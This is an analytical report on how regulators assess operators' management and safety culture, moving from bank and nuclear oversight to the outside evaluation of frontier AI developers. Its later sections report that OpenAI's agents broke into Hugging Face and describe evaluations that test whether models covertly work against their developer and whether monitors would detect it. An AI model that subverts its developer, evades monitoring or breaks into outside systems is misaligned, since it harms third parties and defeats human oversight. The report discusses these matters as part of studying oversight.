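Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

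Supervisors had seen many of the weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023 and led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. In late 2021 examiners criticised how the bank planned for a loss of funding. In May 2022 they found weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit. Yet they rated its management satisfactory until August 2022, when they lowered both the management grade and the overall grade from 2 to 3.

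They then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement in which a bank promises to correct specified weaknesses, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The review found that supervisors had been slow to recognise how serious the problems were and to make the bank fix them. Staff spoke of pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. No rule required formal action by a certain date once a bank had a certain grade or number of overdue findings.

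Michelle Bowman, who took over Barr's role in 2025, has by contrast criticised the management grade as too subjective and argued that examiners focus too much on procedures and too little on financial risks. The case partly supports her, because the examiners wrote a great deal about governance but were slow to criticise the bank's exposure to rising interest rates. However, their findings about its board and risk managers were correct, and nobody acted on them in time.

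In November 2025 the Federal Reserve relaxed its separate rating system for large bank holding companies, the parents of banks. A company can now count as "well managed" with a deficient rating in one of the system's three components, unless that rating is the most severe. Silicon Valley Bank's parent had one such deficient rating in 2022, for governance and controls, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule. In October 2025 two other agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed limiting formal criticism mainly to practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. At the end of 2025, the agencies were still revising CAMELS itself, whose definitions dated from 1996.

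### From a request for a plan to a shutdown

A regulator normally begins with the mildest response that might work. It asks the operator to explain the cause of a problem and submit a plan, with dates, for fixing it. If the plan is poor or the operator misses the dates, the regulator can inspect more often, demand an outside assessment or call in the chief executive. It can then impose binding measures, such as an order to correct a fault, a fine, or a limit on output like the one the FAA put on Boeing. As a last resort, it can stop the work or withdraw the licence. British safety inspectors can issue an improvement notice, which sets a deadline for correcting a breach, or a prohibition notice, which can stop a dangerous activity at once.

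Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the reasoning in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Most operators will cooperate if the regulator is reasonable, and persuasion is cheaper than a court case. But persuasion works much better when the operator believes tougher measures will follow if persuasion fails. If the danger is immediate, such as a vessel about to burst, the regulator should act at once rather than begin by asking for a plan.

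The NRC makes the return to normal oversight gradual as well. Before a plant can leave column 4, it must carry out the commitments listed in a formal letter, and inspectors must confirm that they worked. The NRC may then continue some extra oversight for up to two years. The 2023 review found that none of the five plants that had been through this process, including an NRC culture assessment, had later returned to column 3 or 4. This result is encouraging, but five plants are too few to prove that the process worked.

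Deciding the triggers in advance helps most when action is expensive. Closing a plant costs money from the first day, while no one sees the accident it prevents. The operator can always offer another explanation or ask for a few more weeks, and each delay looks small. Officials can resist this pressure more easily if they agreed on a threshold before they knew which company would cross it. Operators also benefit because they know what to expect and can see whether competitors get the same treatment.

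A trigger can make it harder for regulators to do nothing while still leaving room for judgement about the final response. For example, bank supervisors could be required to take formal action whenever a serious finding about a board remains open for 12 months, unless a senior official explains in writing why not.

With fixed triggers, an operator just below a threshold may put its effort into contesting the colour of a finding instead of fixing the cause, and no list of triggers will include every kind of danger. A regulator can also move the threshold, as the NRC did in 2015 and 2026. Both changes required a vote by the commissioners, but Morgan Lewis reports that staff will in future be able to make such changes by informing the commissioners, sometimes in unpublished notes, unless a majority decides to take up the matter.

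## How well such assessments predict accidents

A regulator that steps up its inspections after a poor assessment assumes that the operator is more likely to have an accident. Much of the support for this assumption comes from accident investigations, which examine only operators that had accidents.

### What accident reports leave out

Suppose 10 of an industry's 1,000 plants have a major accident. Investigators find a large maintenance backlog at nine of the 10 and call it a warning sign in their reports. They are right only if such backlogs were less common at the other 990 plants, which nobody investigated.

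If ten of 1,000 plants had an accident, and nine of those ten had a backlog, the value of a backlog as a warning depends on how many of the other 990 plants also had one. If 300 did, then 9 of the 309 plants with a backlog had an accident (2.9 per cent), compared with 1 of the 691 without (0.14 per cent). A plant with a backlog was about 20 times as likely to have an accident, although 300 of the 309 had none. If 850 did, the figures are 1.0 and 0.7 per cent, and the backlog was almost useless as a warning. The ten accident reports would be the same in both cases.

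The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers made a similar mistake when they compared only the flights with damaged rings.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people thought an episode's outcome had been more likely if they knew how it had ended. An investigator who knows that acid ate through a reactor head will treat each clogged filter as a clue, but the staff saw the filters among thousands of other problems.

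The National Academies' committee was not explicitly asked to examine safety culture for *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), but it quickly concluded that a weak safety culture in Japan had been an important factor in the accident. That may well be right, but one accident can't show how common a weak safety culture is among operators that never have an accident.

Supporters of organisational assessments make three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that scores *correlate* with safety, which researchers can test by comparing many sites at one time, including those that have had no trouble. The second is that scores *predict* safety, which requires recording the scores first and then tracking safety at the same sites. The third is that being assessed *improves* safety, which requires comparing assessed sites with similar unassessed ones, preferably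 with the assessed sites chosen at random.

### Culture scores at American nuclear plants

An early review for the NRC found that evidence of a link between culture and safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) supplied some of the missing evidence for nuclear plants in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. Two of them worked for the NRC and the third for INPO.

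In the summer of 2010, a survey went to randomly chosen staff at 63 sites, 97 per cent of those operating in the United States. It produced 2,876 usable responses, about 46 per site. The researchers averaged each site's answers to 60 questions and compared the averages with the site's performance in 2010 and 2011.

The table gives some of the correlations, which can range from –1 to 1. A negative correlation here means that sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks results that would be unlikely if there were no relationship.

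| Measure of performance | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | –0.37* | –0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | –0.21 | –0.36* |
| Findings about how the site identifies and fixes problems | –0.37* | –0.27* |
| Findings about human performance | –0.28* | –0.12 |
| Column in the NRC's Action Matrix | –0.23 | –0.30* |
| Events caused by human error | –0.36* | –0.22 |
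| Production lost to unplanned events | –0.11 | –0.31* |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | –0.25 |

The study correlated the overall culture score with 11 measures over two years. Of the 22 correlations, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The measures overlap, so this comparison is rough, but the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The relationships are still too weak to be much use for predicting what will happen at a single plant. A correlation of –0.27 means that the culture score accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in next year's shutdowns. If both followed a bell curve, a plant in the worse half for culture would have a 59 per cent chance of being in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

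The study supports the claim that scores correlate with performance. It gives weaker support to the claim that they predict it, because a plant that had trouble in 2010 may simply have continued to have trouble in 2011. The researchers did not test whether the survey added anything to what the NRC could already tell from the plant's 2010 record. Results for individual parts of the survey were also unstable. Staff ratings of training had a correlation of –0.46 with shutdowns in the same year, the strongest of any part of the survey, but only –0.09 with shutdowns in the next.

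One group of questions asked staff to rate statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". The average rating was 6.5 out of 7, and because almost everybody agreed, the answers were nearly useless for distinguishing one site from another. Answers about whether colleagues question and report what they see were more useful. Their correlations with complaints to the NRC were –0.41 and –0.48 in the two years.

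No site in the study had a major accident, and the researchers chose less serious events because major accidents are rare. They also warned that a single survey can't establish cause. But a conference paper by Miller, Hammond and colleagues (2019) cites the study, among others, as evidence that safety performance improves as safety culture does. The survey took place only once, so it could not show whether any plant's culture had improved.

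### Safety climate and injuries

Researchers have studied ordinary workplaces far more than nuclear plants. They usually compare injuries with *safety climate*, which is what employees think of their organisation's safety policies, procedures and practices. A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies.

In *Workplace Safety* (2009), Christian, Bradley and colleagues found that a group's safety climate was more closely related to accidents and injuries than an individual's own view of that climate. Morrow and her colleagues report an average correlation of –0.39 between group climate and safety outcomes across six studies, but this average combines injuries from before and after the survey.

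Whether a survey comes before or after an injury matters because an injury can change people's opinions of management. If a press crushes somebody's hand in March, the whole workshop may give management a poor score in June. A researcher who compares the June survey with that year's injuries will find a correlation, even if a survey in February would not have predicted the injury.

*Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) tested both whether a group's safety climate predicts later injuries and whether injuries predict later climate. In 11 samples where the climate survey came first, its correlation with later injuries was –0.24. In ten where the injuries came first, the correlation was –0.29. So climate helps to predict injuries, but past injuries predict climate slightly better. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke had found that climate was the better predictor.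 Beus and colleagues thought the difference might be because Clarke combined individual and group results.

The –0.24 is an average of very different results. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation in a particular setting could be anywhere from –0.65 to 0.18, so in some workplaces a good score may predict nothing. The studies counted injuries for an average of about nine months after the survey, and those that counted for longer found weaker correlations. A regulator should therefore be wary of relying on a three-year-old survey.

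Staff's view of how committed managers were to safety was the most dependable predictor of accidents, at –0.30. Their opinions of safety procedures and communication predicted accidents no better than chance, though only four small samples covered them. Some surveys also asked how dangerous the job was, which exaggerated the effect of safety climate. The danger of a job depends on the type of work as well as the company, so a roofer at an excellent company may still face more danger than a clerk.

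Injury counts also depend on reporting, and Beus and colleagues cite a government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported. If a good climate encourages people to report minor injuries, a site with a better climate may record more of them, which would hide part of the benefit.

All these studies concern ordinary injuries. At the nuclear plants, the rate of worker accidents was the only one of the 11 measures with no significant link to the overall culture score in either year. At Texas City, the injury rate fell while serious process hazards remained. A plant could also have a rising injury rate but few serious process hazards. A survey that predicts injuries such as falls and cuts may therefore not help predict an explosion.

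### Whether being assessed makes a site safer

Regulators such as the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) often inspect a site because somebody has complained or been hurt. If injuries fall afterwards, the inspection may have reduced them, or the site may have just returned to normal after an unusually bad year. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that comparing such sites with uninspected ones can be badly misleading, even after statistical adjustment.

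California chose some of its inspections at random, which avoids this difficulty. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries by 26 per cent. The study found no sign that jobs, sales or company survival suffered. The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injury rates could have been as small as 2 per cent.

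The same researchers then studied a much larger federal programme, in which OSHA used a lottery to choose which workplaces with high injury rates to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. The selected workplaces had 3 per cent fewer injuries involving time off work over four years. Only about 80 per cent of them received an inspection, and for these the estimated reduction was 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

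*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later gave a higher figure for the programme of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9 per cent. The longer period may explain some of the difference. Arnold Ventures also calls its lower figure conservative, because 24 per cent of the workplaces that were not chosen were inspected within the next three years. However, the lower figure follows an analysis plan that the researchers registered in advance, which is a reason to give it more weight.

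Other evaluations of the federal programme have produced conflicting results. *Evaluation of OSHA's SST Program Using a Randomized Controlled Trial Design* (Cave, Dieterle and colleagues, 2017) reported a trial at 2,520 workplaces that found no significant effect, though the trial lacked the statistical power to detect a modest one. The paper also compared 7,045 workplaces on either side of the injury rate that triggered an inspection, and again found no significant effect. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) also used OSHA's cut-off, but found that inspections reduced injuries. Their 2017 working paper estimated the reduction at 1.6 cases per 100 full-time workers, counting those that led to time off, restricted duties or a job transfer.

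Inspections probably prevent some ordinary injuries, but the effect seems modest, and the first Californian result may have been somewhat too high. These studies covered ordinary workplace inspections, so they don't show that interviewing managers or studying safety culture has the same effect.

Certification comes closer to an assessment of management. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for safety management systems, and outside auditors certified companies against it. Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found that even before certification, workplaces seeking it had fewer injuries and illnesses than similar ones. They then compared changes over time at certified workplaces and matched uncertified ones, and estimated that certification itself reduced injury and illness cases by 20 per cent.

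This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but companies chose when to apply. A new manager who cares about safety might seek a certificate and replace the old guardrails in the same year, and the certificate's estimated effect would then include the effect of the new guardrails. The same doubt applies to Lo, Pagell and colleagues' study of 211 American manufacturers (2014). *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance* found larger safety gains where operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects others. If that holds, management systems may be most useful in the kinds of plant where major accidents happen.

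None of these studies measured major accidents, and a trial that assigned inspections by lottery could hardly do so, because such accidents are too rare. Suppose inspections halved a plant's yearly risk of a disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. A one-year trial with 10,000 inspected plants and 10,000 uninspected ones, more than most industries have, would produce about five accidents at the inspected plants and ten at the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

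### What a warning about one site is worth

Even an assessment that predicts fairly well will be wrong about many sites. Suppose a regulator oversees 100 sites, of which 10 are weak. Its assessment flags 70 per cent of the weak sites and mistakenly flags 20 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sites | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound sites | 18 | 72 | 90 |
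| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 25 flagged sites (28 per cent) are weak. The assessment flags most of the weak sites, but it also flags a fifth of the sound ones, and there are far more sound sites than weak ones. A regulator that closed every flagged site would close 18 sound ones.

The flag is still informative. Three of the 75 unflagged sites, or 4 per cent, are weak, and a flagged site is seven times as likely to be weak. If inspectors look closely at the 25 flagged sites, they will visit between three and four for each weak one, compared with ten if they choose sites at random. A flag justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a site is weak. The regulator also needs to visit some of the unflagged sites, because three of them are weak.

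A second assessment helps if its errors differ from those of the first. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were unrelated, about 58 per cent of the sites that both flagged would be weak. The second flag adds much less if both teams rely on the same documents and interviews.

The share of flagged sites that are actually weak also depends on which sites the regulator assesses. If 40 of the 100 sites were weak, the same assessment would flag 40 sites, and 28 of those flagged (70 per cent) would be weak. This is a good reason for the NRC to save its full culture assessments for plants whose performance has already declined. If it assessed every plant this way, a much larger share of its flags would be false alarms.

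When OSHA chose workplaces to inspect by their injury rates, it visited many firms that were obeying all the rules, according to a researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank. It also missed dangerous firms that reported their injuries inaccurately or whose hazards had not yet seriously hurt anyone. Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using a statistical model to choose where to inspect.

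The 70 and 20 per cent in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for culture assessments. Measuring them would require another way to identify the weak sites, and accidents are too rare to provide one. If the yearly risk were 1 in 1,000 at each weak site and 1 in 10,000 at each sound one, the 100 sites together would have about one accident every 53 years, with an almost even chance that it was at a sound site.

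### False comfort and paperwork

Critics argue that, besides being inaccurate, an assessment may make a plant less safe by convincing managers that they can stop worrying. Esso's management system received a favourable assessment about six months before the Longford explosion. Preparing files for an audit also takes time that engineers could spend looking for faults in the plant.

In their 2024 paper *Audit masquerade*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae found that the corrective actions following safety audits mostly dealt with paperwork and other superficial matters, and seldom with serious hazards. An auditor can spot a missing signature more easily than a badly designed pump, and the company can correct it faster and for far less money.

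Accident investigations can produce similar results. *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare* (Lea, 2025) reviews research on what investigators recommend after patients are harmed. The recommendations tended to focus on individuals' behaviour rather than underlying faults in the system. Lea also notes a growing concern that they add to "safety clutter", rules and forms that take up time without making anyone safer.

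The best reply is that a regulator has to judge operators somehow, and without an assessment it will probably rely on reputation or a record of few accidents. Davis-Besse had a good reputation while its reactor head was corroding. A modestly accurate assessment can improve on this if the regulator uses it to decide where to look next. Assessments can also be cheap. A federal workplace inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so if each one prevented 0.8 serious injuries, the agency spent about $4,250 per injury prevented. The critics' examples may reflect poor assessments rather than a flaw in assessment itself. In Gujarat, better rules for auditors made their reports far more accurate.

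This is a good reason to use assessments to find problems, but a much weaker reason to use them to reassure people. A favourable report should state what the assessors did not examine, so that a board doesn't mistake a review of the documents for a check on the plant. After an audit, the regulator can count how many corrective actions changed the equipment, the staffing or the way people do a job, and how many changed only a document.

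Regulators could also test their own judgement at little cost. Before each assessment, they could decide which later events would count as evidence of weakness, such as failed valve tests or unplanned shutdowns. They could then track the sites they rated well as carefully as those they rated badly, and compare the results after a few years. Inspectors who don't know the earlier ratings should collect the evidence, because people who expect a site to be weak tend to search it harder for problems.

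## Who may assess frontier AI developers, and against what

In the United States and the European Union, a company needs no licence to train a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day. Unlike nuclear reactor operators, frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can start work without a regulator approving their management. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release.

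Governments gave outsiders more to check at frontier AI developers in 2025 and 2026. Some of the new rules require developers to publish information, others require them to hire an auditor, and the European Union's allow officials to examine models directly. Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let assessors work inside their companies, on terms the two developers largely set.

### State laws in America

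California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Each must publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it identifies and limits severe risks from its models. The framework must cover the developer's danger thresholds, safeguards, internal governance and use of outside assessors.

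The developer must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, or if it makes a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They send the same office regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

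Under SB 53, an outsider can compare a developer's conduct with its published promises, but the developer writes those promises. An audit against an operator's own procedure has the same weakness. A vague framework is also harder to breach than a precise one. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before writing stricter rules, and argues that the state needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators.

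New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It creates an office for frontier AI in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department has long examined how companies are managed, but not companies that train AI models.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. The value of these audits will depend heavily on whether the auditor can question the developer's framework or only check compliance with it. An auditor who can only check compliance might confirm that the developer ran every test in its framework but have no grounds for mentioning a dangerous capability that none of the tests covered.

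### The European Union

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. If these aren't enough to show whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code.

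The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, which is harder to treat as a cost of doing business than California's $1 million.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security addresses some of the same matters that a nuclear regulator assesses. Developers that sign it must decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it day to day, who monitors it and who provides assurance that the arrangements work. They must also give these people enough money, staff and computing power.

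Signatories also promise to promote a healthy risk culture. The code suggests signs of one, including leaders who set the right tone, staff who can challenge decisions, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. An assessor should ask for the survey results broken down by team.

Under the code, qualified outside evaluators should test the riskiest models, unless the developer has searched for such evaluators and failed to appoint any. Few of them exist, so the exception is realistic, but it also means that a shortage can weaken the rule.

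### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The National Law Review describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that people fix the problems they reveal.
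- An external auditor or evaluator tests the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The layers resemble those above a nuclear plant's corrective-action programme. But the Accord is voluntary, and no agency supervises it. It does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, what auditors should test or what the committee must do about a serious finding. A developer could hire an inexperienced auditor, agree a narrow scope, keep the report private and still comply. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time.

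| Instrument | Publication and reporting | Outside audit | Official inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, as passed in 2025 | Framework, a report on each new model, critical incidents | The developer describes its own use of assessors | Officials receive reports but make no routine inspections |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | Follows California's approach | A state office oversees developers |
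| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Every year from 2028 | Relies mainly on the outside auditor |
| EU AI Act and its code | Technical documents for officials, serious incidents | The code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | The Commission can examine documents, models and source code |
| White House Accord | None required | An auditor or evaluator of the company's choice | None |

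### Accenture at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who have almost the same access to the company as an employee, on a lasting basis. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator six days later. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty's staff will assess models' alignment, test their safeguards and try to make them misbehave. The announcement also says that embedded evaluators in general should be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments.

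This broader role is close to the organisational assessments that nuclear regulators carry out. For now it is mostly an intention because, as Anthropic acknowledges, there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The deal isn't exclusive, and Anthropic plans to appoint other evaluators while Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

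Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for in-house AI safety evaluation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic believes the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Anthropic has also discussed embedded work with METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models and would fund its own work.

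### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried a small version of the idea. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They were accompanied by OpenAI employees on site and had to use company devices that never left the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

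OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the same week that California sued it over the year's incidents. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes many of the terms. In the table below, a checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

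| Assessor | Task | Access and length |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models might covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures its own tests missed | Samples of checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
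| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety-case documents |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to monitor training and correct faults | Researchers inside the company, using Goodfire's own software |

Apollo's task is the most precisely defined. It will test the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Because an assessor can try to refute these claims, the exercise resembles a review of a safety case.

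METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on the scope of a further assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how test results influence decisions to release a model. That study would be the programme's most direct examination of management. The initial assessments test models and technical controls. As thezvi points out, none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

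### Limits on access and publication

The assessors have much less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's researchers must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

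OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That is better than a fixed list, but an engineer with doubts about a colleague's work may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It agreed not to withhold data simply because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

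Some secrecy is reasonable, because a stolen model could be dangerous and developers fear that assessors might take valuable methods to a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which usually delay a move from one employer to another. But OpenAI decides what counts as confidential, and outsiders can't tell whether its decisions are right.

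The rules on publication have improved for at least some assessors. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the gpt-oss model, a nondisclosure agreement required it to get the company's approval for its public account. After the summer 2026 pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the summary, and the assessors could not independently disclose that it had done so.

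Apollo will publish two reports, with a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, which gives readers a warning even when they can't see the evidence.

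Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although these may be more capable than any model the public can buy. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than an auditor.

In September, OpenAI also published four areas and seven principles for outside assessments. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers commonly give companies this time, which is sensible for a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The delay is harder to justify for a finding about poor management, because the company could use the time to explain the finding away.

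### Who counts as independent

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. According to The Straits Times, they said frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it. They also ruled out any payment that depends on the findings.

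Accenture has difficulty meeting the condition on other business because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025 (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). An Accenture manager might worry that a damaging report would cost the company much more than its evaluation fees. But Accenture has many other clients, so losing Anthropic would hurt it less than it would hurt a small firm. Its hope of evaluating other developers could make it more careful about accuracy or more anxious to seem agreeable.

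METR avoids the problem of fees by taking no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR also depends on developers for access. When it assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the public summary, though METR approved the final text.

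An assessor also has a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that might one day buy it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. Goodfire refused, which suggests that it values its independence.

In the Gujarat trial, false reports fell sharply when somebody other than the plant chose and paid the auditor. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has such an arrangement. Paying assessors from a pooled fund would mean that a developer no longer paid its assessor directly, but the developer could still choose the assessor, so a separate body would also need to make the appointment.

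Random assignment would be difficult with so few qualified assessors. In 2026 METR investigated OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also helped test OpenAI's monitoring, assessed an Anthropic model and then agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run. OpenAI would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement for METR, which gives METR some bargaining power. But if METR consistently overlooked a type of problem, several assessments would miss it.

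People also move between organizations in this small field. One writer of the Carnegie report on SB 53 works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves spread expertise, as staff loans do at INPO, but INPO's reviewers work alongside a regulator that can close a plant.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property.

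Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

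OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI also said that the breach went beyond what they had described in their public letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the allegation involved giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation.

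The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, even to a well-meaning recipient, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But whatever OpenAI's motive, other employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after contact with outside assessors, and they can't tell what the three did wrong. The cautious response is to tell assessors as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing a clear rule on what staff may share with an assessor.

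SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so an engineer has clearer protection when reporting a concealed failure to a government official than to an evaluator.

### What a licensed industry has

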